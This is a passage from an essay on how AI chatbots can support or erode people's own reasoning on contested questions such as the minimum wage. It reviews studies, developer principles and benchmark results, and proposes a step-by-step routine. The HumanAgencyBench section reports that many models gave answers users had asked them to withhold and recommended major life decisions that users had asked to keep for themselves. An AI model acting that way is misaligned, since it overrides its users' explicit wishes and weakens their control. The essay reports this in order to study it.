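An AI that has found a flaw in an argument can point it out or ask a question that helps the user find it. Suppose a columnist argues that wage rises close businesses, citing one café that shut after the last rise. The AI could say that the conclusion doesn't follow or ask whether one café is enough to show it. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested both approaches on 204 people, who judged whether arguments about socially divisive claims were logically valid. People who got questions were better at spotting flawed arguments than people who got explanations or no help.

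This experiment is one of the more relevant to contested questions because it used political arguments. But it tested only logic, which has right answers, and the AI was always correct. Participants could also see the AI's questions while they judged. The AI must have already identified the weak point to ask a good question about the café, so the voter practises evaluating flaws but not finding them, and she may still miss the next one if nobody asks her about it.

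Having AI ask questions has worked in other settings too, but with drawbacks. *Designing Against Deskilling* describes a later experiment on creative work in which an AI that drew out people's own ideas preserved the quality of those ideas and people's sense of ownership, but made the work feel harder. The paper also cites findings that withholding answers can demotivate weaker students and make them more dependent on the system, and that some students get around the restriction.

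### Chatbots that argue with their users

Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, propose going further and designing chatbots to argue. The title plays on the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that repeat patterns from their training data without understanding them. The proposal gives one chatbot four characters:

- The Socratic parrot questions the user's starting assumptions.
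- The Cynical parrot attacks the user's position and arguments.
- The Eclectic parrot offers alternative views.
- The Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies and weak reasoning.

In their example, a child wants to persuade his parents to buy him a new smartphone. An ordinary chatbot gives him a list of persuasive tactics without asking why he needs the phone. The Socratic parrot asks for his reasons, and he replies that all his friends have new phones and his is a bit old. The Cynical parrot then asks whether wanting to fit in is his best argument.

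This gives the child practice at defending a position, which he wouldn't get from a list of tactics. But the parrots also do some of his thinking. The Eclectic parrot suggests that he look for ways a new phone would help with his education, so he doesn't have to come up with what is probably his best argument. If parrots supplied every objection to the voter's view of the minimum wage, she might get good at answering objections without getting better at anticipating them.

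Musi and colleagues tried their instructions on three language models but not on users. Their approach also depends on the user's willingness to argue, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that arguing more doesn't always bring people closer to the experts' view. A good test would have people argue with the parrots for several weeks and then write alone about a new issue.

### When guidance doesn't build skill

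The guided version of Althea combined several of these remedies, such as asking people for a provisional judgment before giving them more evidence. People who tried Althea in interviews often felt it helped them think. One said, "I know why I believe this now, not just what the answer is." Yet in the trial, it did not measurably improve people's skill at judging new claims afterward.

Removing the verdict that the guided version eventually gave might not solve the problem, because Althea also did most of the work that came before it. It split each claim into smaller questions, found the evidence, summarised the arguments on both sides, and looked up each source's political leaning and accuracy record. Across both versions, the median user message was 35 characters long, about the length of "What do other sources say about it?" Guided users also reported no more mental effort than people who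 simply received a verdict. A chatbot that gives the voter sorted arguments about the minimum wage could leave her with just as little practice at finding and judging them, even if it never told her how to vote.

Churina and colleagues report that guided users at least kept using several checking strategies. But their measure of persistence is hard to interpret because it records the size of the change since the first session and ignores its direction. A large fall in strategy use would look the same as a large rise.

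One session with Althea may also have been too little practice, and people then lost all of its help at once. Churina and colleagues suggest spreading practice over several sessions, adding quizzes, and making people work out the verdict again for themselves. A tool could also withdraw its help gradually, as many teachers do. It might check one employment study with the voter, comment on her attempt at the next, and then leave her to check a third alone. This design is plausible but would need a trial with new questions and a delayed test.

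People can also practice reasoning by searching without help, but this works only if they keep doing it. In the interviews, many people who tried to check a claim without Althea gave up within five minutes.

### What developers do

The main chatbots have study modes that follow some of this advice. *Designing Against Deskilling* names ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode, which all emphasise guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning. But a student has to choose the mode and can go back to an ordinary chat when she wants the answer. The voter, who isn't studying, may never think to use one.

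Developers have also published principles for ordinary conversations. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the significant positions fairly when people disagree. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asked the model to give balanced information on contested questions, generally not to volunteer opinions on heated political issues, and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It made an exception for reliance that people would endorse on reflection, such as that of someone who wants working code and not a programming lesson. Under either company's principles, the voter should get a fair account of the arguments about the minimum wage before anyone tells her how to vote.

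Models don't always behave as their developers intend. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that might support users' control over their own lives. They had an AI write 500 user messages for each behaviour and another AI mark the replies. Two of the six matter most here:

- **Encouraging learning.** Users asked for help in working something out and said they didn't want the answer. A reply lost seven of its ten points for giving the answer anyway. The average score was 34%, and the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 62%.
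- **Leaving important decisions to the user.** Users asked the model to make a major life decision for them and said they would act on its reply. The average was 39%. Among developers, Anthropic's models averaged 60% and xAI's 18%.

Typical replies to the learning requests explained the method and then stated the answer. On life decisions, models usually expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action. Scores also varied widely between models from the same company. OpenAI's o3 scored 49% on leaving decisions to the user, while its GPT-4.1 scored 4%.

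These scores describe models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may do better. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as an objective measure of agency or as something to maximise. They tested single messages instead of conversations and deliberately avoided political and religious values, so the benchmark doesn't show how models handle contested questions. Still, many of the models gave answers they had been asked to withhold, so asking a chatbot to withhold its answer may not be enough.

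A model that supports one kind of agency may not support others. Anthropic's models scored highest overall on supporting agency but lowest on respecting unusual values, such as a strong preference for palindromes over money. A model that readily questions what its user says may help her think about the minimum wage, but it may also push her towards conventional priorities she doesn't share.

### The objection that people want direct answers

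A critic could say that these remedies solve a problem most users don't think they have. Someone who asks whether the minimum wage should rise wants an answer, and a chatbot that replies with questions may only annoy her, which companies have a reason to avoid. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that an experienced user may know her question is ambiguous and still prefer one full reply to a round of clarifying questions.

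Some evidence suggests that people dislike what might help them reason. Participants in the Althea trial rated most sessions above 4.4 out of 5, but those who had to judge new claims without a tool rated that session 3.5. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of a chatbot. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to point out problems in users' reasoning.

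| Rating out of 5 | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 4.41 | 3.76 |
| Trust | 4.26 | 3.73 |

People who talked to the more critical chatbot became less confident in 14% of discussions, compared with 4% for the ordinary one, though this difference was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Less confidence may be appropriate on a contested question, but people probably don't enjoy it. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. They also didn't compare giving direct answers with asking questions, so their experiment supports only part of the objection.

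Some people don't want a verdict from AI. One participant in the Althea trial, who worked in the media, wanted an AI to fetch documents and said, "I don't want it to tell me what to think." What a person wants may also change over time. A student might want to be given the answer tonight, but want to be able to work it out alone on the day of the exam.

The objection is strongest against designs that refuse to answer, because adults are entitled to ask for a verdict, and someone with a good reason to want one quickly shouldn't have to pass a reasoning test first. It is much weaker against designs that give the answer on request. In the 704-person experiment, people could always ask for the full answer, and most of those with the assistant never did. The experiment used fraction problems, and people may be less patient with political questions. Still, a chatbot could begin with the main considerations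 on the minimum wage and give its conclusion only if the voter wanted it.

### A routine for one contested question

The voter could follow the routine below with any chatbot, without waiting for developers. "Tested" means a randomised experiment found that the step protected people's later performance without AI, at least in some subject. "Partly tested" means the evidence is weaker or comes from something similar. Nobody has tested the whole routine, or any step's effect on lasting skill with contested questions.

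| Step | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate the facts in dispute from the values. How many jobs might go? How much does a lost job matter compared with a pay rise? | Only plausible | It should stop her handing over a value judgment by accident, but there is no trial of it. |
| 2. Write down an answer, the reasons for it and how confident you are. Don't show the chatbot yet. | Partly tested | Answering first made people less likely to follow an AI's mistakes, but it hasn't been shown to build skill. |
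| 3. Ask the chatbot for hints and questions, and tell it not to give a conclusion. Repeat this if it does. | Tested, in mathematics | In the trial in Turkey, a tutor that gave hints prevented the loss that an ordinary chatbot caused, though students did no better than without AI. |
| 4. Open and read a good source on each side. | Partly tested | People who searched for themselves in the Althea trial did better on new claims, but the researchers hadn't randomised them, and searching can mislead people about fresh stories. |
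| 5. Write the best case against your own answer, then ask the chatbot what you missed. | Only plausible | It gives her practice at finding objections before the chatbot supplies them. |
| 6. Close the chat and write your final answer as if to someone who could lose by it. | Partly tested | People remember what they produce themselves better than what they read, but memory isn't reasoning. |
| 7. Note which parts the chatbot did, and do one of them yourself next time. | Partly tested | Messages about people's AI use helped with fractions, but software wrote those messages. |

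She doesn't have to do this for every measure on the ballot. As Hardwig says, people can choose where to think for themselves, and she might choose the minimum wage because she knows people whose jobs and pay depend on it.
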